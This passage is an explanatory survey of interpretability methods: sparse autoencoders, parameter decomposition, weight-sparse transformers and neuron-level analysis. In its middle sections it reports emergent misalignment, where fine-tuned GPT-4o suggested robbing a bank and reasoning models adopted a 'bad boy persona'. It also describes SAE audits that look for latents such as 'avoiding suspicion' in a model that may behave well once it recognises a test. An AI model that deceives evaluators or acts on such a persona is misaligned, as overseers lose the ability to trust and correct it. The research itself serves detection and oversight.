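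In that test, the researchers generated 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: pairs of headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews from Yelp, and speeches in the US Congress. Of the 60 hypotheses, 45 were statistically significant after a correction for testing 20 at a time, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. For instance, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, while those that asked the reader a question got fewer. Processing the speeches cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. The two rival methods that use a language model to annotate every training example cost about $11 and $70, and took roughly 10 and 15 hours.

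All 15 significant hypotheses that the SAE produced about the headlines remained significant when the regression included five hypotheses from a previous study of the same headlines. For Congress, 28 of 33 remained significant after controlling for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to the two parties.

The SAE's lead over its rivals was smaller in prediction than in the count of hypotheses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the SAE's 20 hypotheses about headlines together scored 0.69, and the rivals' scored between 0.62 and 0.66. The tests also rely on a language model to mark the texts correctly. They don't establish what causes clicks, because Upworthy showed readers one of two headlines at random, and two headlines can differ in many ways at once.

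A large dictionary also produces many false positives. If someone tests 65,536 latents at the usual 5% threshold, about 3,300 will look significant by chance. Movva and colleagues deal with this by choosing hypotheses on one part of the data and testing them on another. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses a dictionary from an outside body of text, so the hypotheses exist before anyone examines the data, and then applies formal tests to the whole set.

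In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use SAE latents to find unusual behaviors in language models. They feed text to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record each latent's highest value in each document. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, so one SAE can be used to compare many models. For example, when they compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often. One co-author is Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had made SAEs a lower priority earlier that year.

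Jiang and colleagues' best example comes from the training data of Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. They searched 10,000 training examples for latents in the prompts that co-occurred with unexpected latents in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX co-occurred with latents for "hope", because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data did not find this pattern.

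The researchers then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, especially when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It even did so on some coding questions, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B never did. According to the Tulu-3 paper, the phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. This discovery is unusually well confirmed because neither the new prompts nor the paper depends on the SAE being right. The flaw is rather harmless, however, and a simple count of repeated phrases might have found the phrase, though not what triggers it.

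In these studies the latents describe text, and they could do this equally well even if no model used them to compute anything. To learn about a model's internal workings, researchers have to apply an SAE to that model.

### The toxic persona

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, they asked it for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to look for the reason.

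They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its original training data. They then gave 44 prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased across nine misaligned versions, and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original model with each of these and selected the 10 that produced the most misalignment while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

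The strongest of these, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Its activation had only the tenth-largest increase, so the researchers needed the steering test to single it out. Several others respond to sarcasm, which isn't an obvious thing to look for in a model that gives bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns various characters from its original training text. If fine-tuning rewards bad advice, it may strengthen a character who would give it, along with that character's other habits.

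Several results support this explanation. Steering against the toxic persona latent made the misaligned models behave better, and the change in its activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main experiments. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models showed no misalignment on the behavioural test at that level. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent might therefore give an early warning, but once researchers know what to monitor, they could also train a probe for it.

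Some evidence doesn't depend on the SAE. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning models for bad answers, and these models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona". They also cite supporting work by other groups. One of those groups reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models, which confirms the phenomenon more than this account of its cause. Outsiders can't examine GPT-4o's latents, but they can inspect latents of this kind in Andy Arditi's release *Finding Misaligned Persona Features in Open-Weight Models*, which Neuronpedia now hosts.

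Wang and colleagues describe their case as fairly easy. They already knew about the bad behaviour, had prompts that triggered it and could grade it automatically. The fine-tuning was also brief, so the misaligned representations were likely to be among the largest changes. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor who did not know about the problem might have noticed them by reading 100 descriptions, but could not have run the steering test without some measure of bad behaviour. The researchers report that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions. Their report is useful because they tried both, though they did not present it as a controlled comparison.

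### Audits and open dictionaries in 2026

Developers publish a system card with a new model to report how they tested it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was Anthropic's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability. In the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried SAE latents as one of several ways to investigate the model's behaviour. It also used attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences.

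*White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers used gradients to estimate which latents affected a given output. Examples include latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". This is a sensible use of SAEs, since a model may behave well in a test without revealing that it has recognised the test. But it is easy to infer more from these labels than the evidence supports, because a latent can be active on text about guilt even if the model doesn't feel guilty or the text isn't about the model. Anthropic doesn't release its models' weights, so outside researchers can't rerun the analysis.

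Researchers can study many other models with open dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The SAEs cover every layer and have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3. Neuronpedia also lists dictionaries by independent contributors. David Chanin's are for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and Bartosz Cywinski's are for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

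The differences between these suites affect what someone can discover with them. Six of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope* are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, which are closer to the models people use. Its dictionaries were trained on a public dataset, while the Qwen team used its own private data.

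The Qwen team mostly proposes using SAEs on problems that are already known. In one example, a model answers an English question partly in Chinese. The researchers rank the latents by how active they are on the faulty answer, find one for Chinese, and suppress it, after which the model answers in English. The latent helps locate the problem inside the model, but the unwanted Chinese was already visible in the answer.

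Another proposal, closer to discovery, is to record which latents are active on each question in a benchmark and treat the combined set as a fingerprint of what the benchmark tests. A question about the percentage of blue spools and one about the percentage of red socks need the same calculation, so a benchmark with many such questions may be redundant. The method could reveal these overlaps without testing many models. However, it treats each latent as a "micro-capability", which is a much stronger assumption than using latents to generate hypotheses requires. If two latents stand for the same skill, or one latent covers several, the fingerprint will give the wrong number of skills.

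### What counts as a real discovery

A striking latent can mislead researchers even when changing it has the expected effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that can be illustrated with two numbers. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for questions about cats and −1 for questions about dogs, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number is 0 for both, but the model's answer depends on it. A researcher who believes the direction (1, 1) represents "cat" moves the dog activation (−1, 0) along that direction until it has the same component in that direction as the cat activation (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The answer changes because the second number went from 0 to 1, even though the model never used the difference between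 cats and dogs to choose its answer.

Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore count a predicted effect from a targeted intervention as only moderate evidence that a latent plays a role in the model's own computation. Stronger evidence would also rule out the possibility that the effect came through other pathways or from reconstruction error. The evidence for the toxic persona latent meets the moderate standard, and is somewhat stronger than it could be for the latent in the counterexample, because the toxic persona latent is more active in the misaligned models and steering against it reduces their misaligned behaviour.

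It is harder to measure what an SAE fails to find. One approach is to hide known patterns in the data and check whether the method finds them. Jiang and colleagues mixed 10 texts with odd combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, into 990 others. The SAE method recovered the combinations, while a language model's success depended on the order in which it read the texts. Movva and colleagues ran a similar test with five hidden topics from Wikipedia. Their method recovered two exactly and described the other three too narrowly or too broadly. These tests are valuable, but they only cover patterns that the researchers could think of, and an unknown flaw in a large model may be much less clearly defined.

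An SAE can also miss things that would otherwise be easy to notice. The dictionary that Jiang and colleagues used has descriptions for only 61,521 of its 65,536 latents. They suggest that the gap may exist because Goodfire, the company that trained the dictionary, removed many latents it considered harmful, which are among the ones an auditor would most want to see. Any dictionary's reconstruction error may also contain something important. So an SAE can help show that a model has a particular flaw, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

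Better dictionaries might reduce these gaps, as agarriga hopes. According to the essay, Lee Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of theoretical doubts about how transformers represent concepts, and began decomposing the network's weights instead.

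## The view that weights should be decomposed instead

Sharkey co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' early paper on SAEs, so he knew the method well when he gave it up. He now works on parameter decomposition at Goodfire with Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun. Training sets a network's weights, or parameters, which then stay the same for every input, while its activations change. The three argue that an SAE describes only the activations, which many different layers could have produced, so a dictionary of latents can't show how the network computed them.

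A transcoder does model the step from a layer's input to its output, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that it uses a different kind of function, usually a much wider one, which may be able to perform computations that the original layer could not. This makes it hard to use a finding about a transcoder to edit the real weights precisely, or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) makes the positive case that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them.

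This is a good argument against treating latents as parts of the network's mechanism, but a weaker one against using them to describe what the network represents at a given moment, because that description is about activations.

### A matrix as a sum of parts

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, each of which multiplies one activation to produce another. Parameter decomposition splits these weights into components that should meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few of them as possible to produce its output on any given input. Each component should also be as simple as possible, since otherwise the whole network could count as a single component.

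The simplest useful matrix has rank one, which means that it can be written as uvᵀ for two lists of numbers u and v. It measures how much of the direction v the input contains and writes that amount of u. For example, the matrix W with rows (4, −2) and (1, 3) is the sum of two such parts:

W = (1, 2)(1, 1)ᵀ + (3, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

Suppose the input is (1, 1). Its dot product with (1, 1) is 2, so the first part outputs 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). Its dot product with (1, −1) is 0, so the second part outputs (0, 0). The full matrix also outputs (2, 4), so a researcher could ablate the second part (remove it wholly or partly) without changing the result. For the input (1, −1), only the second part is needed.

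But W is also the sum of its two columns, (4, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (−2, 3)(0, 1)ᵀ, and this version uses both parts on the input (1, 1). The first version is better if the network mostly receives inputs like (1, 1) and (1, −1), because it uses only one part for each, while the second is better if the inputs are mostly (1, 0) and (0, 1). The weights alone don't determine which version is better, so parameter decomposition needs a dataset too, even though the weights it splits up don't vary with the data.

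### Three versions of the method

Braun, Bushnaq, Sharkey and two colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each component was a complete set of weights for the network. APD used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output on a given input. It kept the k components with the highest estimates and trained them to reproduce the output without the others.

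In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) identify three faults in APD. Every component took up as much memory as the network itself. Researchers had to choose k in advance, and the method found the right components only within a narrow range of settings. APD also relied on gradients, which often predict poorly what happens when a component is removed altogether.

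Their new method, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), reduces the memory cost by learning rank-one parts of individual matrices, called subcomponents. For a matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. To avoid both k and the gradients, SPD trains small networks to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the subcomponent by

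m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, one with g = 0.95 loses at most 5% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can lose any amount. Training requires the output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. As a result, g should stay high only where ablation would change the output.

The random amounts rule out a trivial solution, in which the decomposition has a separate component for every training example and each one reproduces the network's output on its own example. If all the other components were always switched off, this would work perfectly while revealing nothing about the network. But SPD leaves some of the supposedly unimportant components partly on, and these would spoil the output.

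SPD did well on toy networks. For Elhage and colleagues' pentagon network, it used five of its 20 available subcomponents, one for each feature. APD's components for the same network had been about 10% too short. In a harder case, 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, and the researchers weren't sure beforehand how the output matrix should be split. APD had divided it into 100 components, whereas SPD found a single block used on every input. The researchers believe SPD is right because it matches the network's computation more closely. Still, if the correct answer is uncertain even in a toy network, it will be much harder to recognise in a language model.

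The third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), followed in May 2026. Random ablations are unlikely to include the most damaging combinations, so at each training step VPD adjusts the ablations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to change the output as much as possible. It then trains the decomposition so that these ablations change the output less.

Adding (5, 5)(1, 1)ᵀ and (−5, −5)(1, 1)ᵀ to the earlier decomposition of W leaves the total unchanged, because they cancel. On the input (1, 1), ablating both has no effect, but ablating either one alone shifts each coordinate of the output by 10. A method that only tested removing them together might classify both as unimportant. VPD would have to classify both as important, and its penalty on importance discourages it from learning them at all.

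VPD also fixes a gap in how SPD defines simplicity. The parts (1, 2)(1, 0)ᵀ and (1, 2)(0, 1)ᵀ respond to different inputs, but their sum, (1, 2)(1, 1)ᵀ, still has rank one, so a single subcomponent could combine two unrelated mechanisms. VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than in proportion to how often a subcomponent is needed. Two rarely needed subcomponents therefore receive a smaller total penalty than one that combines their mechanisms.

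### A small language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model that they had trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters, but not the tables that convert tokens to activations and back. VPD used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available, and an average token needed 205.

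With all the subcomponents switched on, the model's loss is 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. The loss rises to 2.84 when VPD ablates the unimportant ones by random amounts, and to 2.99 when VPD scales each subcomponent by its estimated importance. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training, so these differences are larger than they look. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the 9.4% with the 10% that OpenAI reported for its SAE on GPT-4, and point out that the SAE replaced one layer while VPD covers the whole model. But GPT-4 is so much larger that we can learn little from the comparison about how VPD would perform on it.

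The decomposition has only limited resistance to adversarial ablation. A long enough search finds combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal severely damages the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320.

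The researchers also compared VPD with single-layer and cross-layer transcoders. For a given number of active parts, VPD preserved the model's predictions better under three ways of counting the parts. However, VPD was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match the output of each layer. When they trained the methods on the same targets, VPD no longer had a consistent lead, although it performed better than the transcoders when tested on a target other than the one used in training.

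VPD's parts were also about as interpretable as those of ordinary transcoders after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. In the test, a language model had to spot the one passage in a set that did not activate a given part, which is easier if the other passages have something in common.

VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting. The transcoders replaced broad latents with narrower ones as their dictionaries grew. But when Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with between half and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number it used hardly changed. They report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed. This is good evidence that the available capacity doesn't determine how finely VPD divides a network, though other settings might.

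### Attention and attribution graphs

VPD can decompose attention, which Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders leave intact. An attention layer contains several heads, which move information between tokens. At every token, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from each earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head moves from that key's token. Researchers usually study one head at a time, but several heads in a layer may perform a single function together.

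In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent are mainly responsible for attention to recent tokens across several heads. Ablating that query subcomponent sharply reduced this attention, while ablating others had little effect. Another query subcomponent is active on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It matches keys for "it" and "there", so the query and keys together detect phrases such as "there is". The detector is rather crude, since it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

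Bushnaq and colleagues also built attribution graphs with subcomponents in place of latents. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. Six were enough when they switched everything else off, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Four of the six carry information about the princess's gender to the next word, and the other two respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

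The prediction from these six subcomponents is very fragile, which makes them a less appealing explanation. Its probability falls below 0.0005 when the other subcomponents are adversarially ablated. When the researchers required the set to withstand such ablations, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to 0.443 under adversarial ablation. The researchers suggest that the six can produce the right answer but don't suppress the pathways that favour other answers. In a second example, closing an angle bracket, the same requirement increases the set from 14 subcomponents to 158.

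Many studies of circuits in language models find small sets of parts with a method like the one that returned six. Bushnaq and colleagues think most of these sets are probably incomplete too. That concern is reasonable, but the small set also predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess", so it contained a real route to the answer even though it left out most of the rest.

The graphs have some of the same weaknesses as those made from latents. They show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. One of the subcomponents that carry the princess's gender also appears to be polysemantic, since it is active on both scientific text and text about women.

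To test whether decomposing the weights makes them easier to edit, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the direction that one subcomponent writes, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked. They compared it with LoRA, a standard way of learning a small adjustment to the weights from examples. With 10 examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit did. They say they chose emoticons because the model had subcomponents devoted to them, so other edits may well be harder.

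### Scale and settings

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, estimates that the largest models used to demonstrate parameter decomposition have about 100 million parameters, 10 to 1,000 times fewer than the Gemma 2 models that already have open SAE dictionaries. It also judges that VPD only partly meets its own requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination.

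*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) claims that on larger models, VPD's decomposition is uninterpretable and edits made with it are poor. Independent tests would be more convincing, because the paper proposes a competing method, but Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet shown that the claim is wrong.

VPD also requires researchers to choose how heavily to weight each of its five training objectives, and what exponent to use in the penalty on importance. SPD was less sensitive to its settings than APD, but they still mattered. With too small a penalty, one input feature in a toy network activated many subcomponents, and with too large a penalty, the decomposition no longer reproduced the output well. Researchers can check results in toy networks against mechanisms they already know, but they can't do this in a language model. There they have to judge the settings by sparsity and by how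 little ablation changes the output, both of which VPD is already trained to optimize.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that requiring perfect robustness in the adversarial test could rule out correct decompositions, because an adversary can add up the small amounts of interference that superposition causes until they change the output. They don't know how much robustness is enough. They also lack a general measure of how simple a component is, and they describe their present penalties as substitutes for one.

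### Models trained with few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by forcing the vast majority of weights to be zero. The resulting models use simpler circuits for particular tasks than dense models do, and some of their neurons track simple concepts, such as how deeply a list is nested. This method restricts the connections between neurons, whereas Anthropic's earlier attempt to train models with sparse activations restricted how many neurons were active.

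With the number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero makes a model less capable, though larger models improve this trade-off. Interpreting a sparse model doesn't explain the dense models already in use, but the same paper proposes training sparse models to match the representations of a dense one and serve as its readable substitute.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in weight-sparse transformers have a describable role. They studied a sparse model trained on Python code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70M. They set sampled weights to zero one at a time and recorded which predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model then wrote up to 100 short computer functions to describe where the weight mattered, such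 as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

They tested a function by removing the weight on every token except those the function applied to. For the function to count as a good description, keeping the weight on those tokens had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it completely, and restoring it only on the other tokens had to undo no more than 25%. The function also could not apply to more than half of all tokens, which ruled out descriptions too broad to be informative.

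The abstract says that 12 to 31% of weights have a single short description, but the figures in the main results vary with the strictness of the test. On one new sample of text, 35% of the nonzero weights passed in the code model and 17% in the sparse story model. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required reliable success across ten new samples, these figures fell to 15% and 9.6%, compared with 1.5% in the dense story model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Most nonzero weights still lack a reliable description, but the share that have one is much larger in the sparse models than in the dense ones.

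The descriptions can reveal structure that a neuron's label would miss. One neuron in the code model is active mainly on numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. However, the functions describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they mostly check one or two nearby tokens. The choice of language model also changed the share of interpretable weights by as much as 30 percentage points, although the share was always higher for the sparse models.

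A readable circuit may still misrepresent what a model does. The story models came from Drori's 2026 post, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The six-part graph for "her" shows how this can happen, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of individual weights does not address this problem.

### Is sparsity still an assumption?

These methods still depend on sparsity, but of a different kind. An SAE assumes that a few latents can describe an activation, while parameter decomposition assumes that a few parts of the weights are enough for any one input. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this on the grounds that a network which used all its mechanisms all the time would not have separable parts. Weight-sparse training makes most of the weights zero by design, but this doesn't show whether ordinary models divide into parts.

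The assumption still allows VPD to keep a part that is needed on almost every token. One of the two subcomponents responsible for attention to recent tokens is needed on 97% of tokens, and the other on nearly all of them. Such parts make the decomposition less sparse, but the model's predictions depend on them.

However, the method also relies on sparsity to separate one part from another. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* includes a toy network with an extra matrix that passes its input along unchanged. SPD correctly represented this two-dimensional matrix as two subcomponents that were always in use, but many other pairs would have added up to the same matrix. Likewise, if every input in the earlier example needed both parts of W, there would be no reason to prefer one way of splitting it over the other. The method can therefore find a mechanism that is active on nearly every token without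 being able to divide it into meaningful parts. If a model pursued some goal throughout a conversation, the weights responsible might well form such a mechanism.

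## The view that neurons, curved shapes or plain-language readouts serve better

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both rest on the assumption that a network's own parts are too tangled to read, so researchers have to train something else to separate them. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire disputed this in an essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons already have one main job and that researchers should go back to studying them directly. Some of his Goodfire colleagues criticize SAEs for a different reason. They object that many concepts take the form of curves, which a dictionary of straight directions breaks up. Anthropic has trained models that describe an activation in ordinary sentences, without a dictionary.

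### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata now argues against a view he helped create. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made one neuron in Inception v1 the standard example of polysemanticity because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When he looked at the images again for something they had in common, he saw a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron is also active for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK adds V-shaped flames to the list. The response to pool tables is good evidence that the neuron detects V shapes, since there would be no reason to expect it if the neuron simply detected two unrelated things, cat faces and car fronts.

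Superposition and Cammarata's "recursive generalization" give different explanations for why one neuron detects several things. Under superposition, a network that runs short of neurons assigns unrelated things to the same neuron because they rarely occur together, so the grouping is close to arbitrary. Cammarata proposes that as a neuron learns, it extends from what it already detects to related things, and from those to others. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

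The blog thezvi quotes a more persuasive example from the essay. A neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses encoded in base64 and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had found an arbitrary mixture until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words in both. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a similar example from physics. Someone who lacked the concept of entropy might conclude that a neuron must be polysemantic because it activates both when a gas gets warmer and when two gases mix.

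Cammarata has broader evidence from the last layer of Inception v1, where almost no neurons were easy to interpret. He reports that after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have persisted in a network of the same size. Still, Inception v1 is an image classifier from 2014, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

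One difficulty is that a person who looks for a property shared by almost any two things can usually find one. This is less of a concern for the V-shape neuron, because it responds to pool tables and flames. But "iy" and "do it yourself" are linked more by history than by a shared property. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

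The argument is partly about words. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. But the problem is also practical, because a researcher who sees only that the neuron is active can't tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car.

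### From 1.7% to 70%

The figures in the essay drew more attention than the cat. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons OpenAI had used GPT-4 to explain. With modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he assigned one main job to roughly 90% of "neuron poles" and two related jobs to about 7%, leaving 2 to 4% unexplained.

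The problem is that the two figures for GPT-2 XL measure different things. The 1.7% matches the share of neurons for which GPT-4's short explanation captured more than half of the variance, while the 70% is the share of neurons with one main meaning. A neuron with one main meaning could easily fail the older test. The small sample is not the problem, since its margin of error is only about 4 percentage points.

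Suppose a neuron is active on 1% of tokens, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10. A label fits all of those tokens, but also an equal number on which the neuron is inactive. The best single prediction for a token that fits the label is 2.5, which captures only about 37% of the variance. The neuron would count as unexplained by the 2023 standard, even though the label describes one coherent function and fits every token that activates the neuron.

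Better explanations must also account for some of the increase, since today's models are far stronger than GPT-4. Measuring how much they contribute would require scoring the old and new explanations of the same neurons with the same test.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% is an even worse comparison, as thezvi also warns, because it changes the model and the unit as well. In many recent language models, each neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

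a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron's value a can be negative because u · x can be negative, and the positive and negative sides of a are the neuron's two poles. If each pole does one thing, an audit that counts poles records two successes for a neuron that does two different things.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion paper Cammarata had promised, appeared on 10 November 2026 and describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The team clusters the small circuits in which a neuron takes part into "modes", and a neuron may have one mode, mostly one, or several. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. They evaluate their descriptions with detection and simulation, among other tests, and use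 random directions as a baseline. That baseline is important because an AI tool that is good at finding themes might find one in almost anything. All five authors, including Cammarata, are at Goodfire, so an independent group still needs to repeat the work.

Nanda also objects that even if every label were correct, a list of what each neuron does by itself would not reveal what groups of neurons do. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which form more than 100 million pairs, not counting larger groups.

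*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, cites two more sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone can have reasonable labels for most of a machine's parts and still know very little about how the machine works.

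Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, and larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. He therefore thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching it for one broad concept such as deception. The most ambitious version of this view, which he calls highly speculative, is that studying neurons might be most of what the field needs.

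### Circuits made of neurons

Other evidence does not depend on judging what a neuron means. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for a particular task, and whether fewer SAE latents would be enough.

Their main task was subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers" it should prefer "like" to "likes". The researchers scored each neuron by its estimated influence on this preference and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then set everything else to its average value and measured

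faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb, M is the full model, C is the model with only the chosen circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. If the three preferences are 5, 4.6 and 1, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. The researchers also checked completeness, which requires that removing the circuit from the full model should destroy the preference.

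About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, which closed the gap with SAEs trained on the same part of the network. Arora and colleagues identify two reasons why earlier studies had found neurons much worse. Those studies had compared latents with the MLP's output, which the layer adds to the residual stream, rather than with the neurons inside the MLP. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. The earlier studies had also used integrated gradients, which estimates a unit's influence by averaging over several steps between two sentences and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed for the given input and needs only one pass. They ran the final tests on the original model, so the approximation affects only which neurons they chose.

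They then turned to a question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied with transcoders: what is the capital of the state containing Dallas? In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The 23 fell into six groups much like those in the transcoder study, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

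This is a serious challenge to SAEs, because the neurons are already part of the model and have no reconstruction error. But a small circuit can still be hard to read, since the 200 neurons could each respond to several unrelated things and still be sufficient for choosing a verb. The researchers selected the 23 neurons and excluded 12 others by hand, and they acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also ask, fairly, that every new dictionary method report how it compares with the neurons.

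### Why neurons don't settle the question

Results about neurons concern the inside of the MLPs. They say much less about the residual stream, where many of the best-known SAEs operate.

The nonlinear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function. Rotating it and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would leave the model's outputs exactly the same. Its individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and researchers need another way to choose which directions to study.

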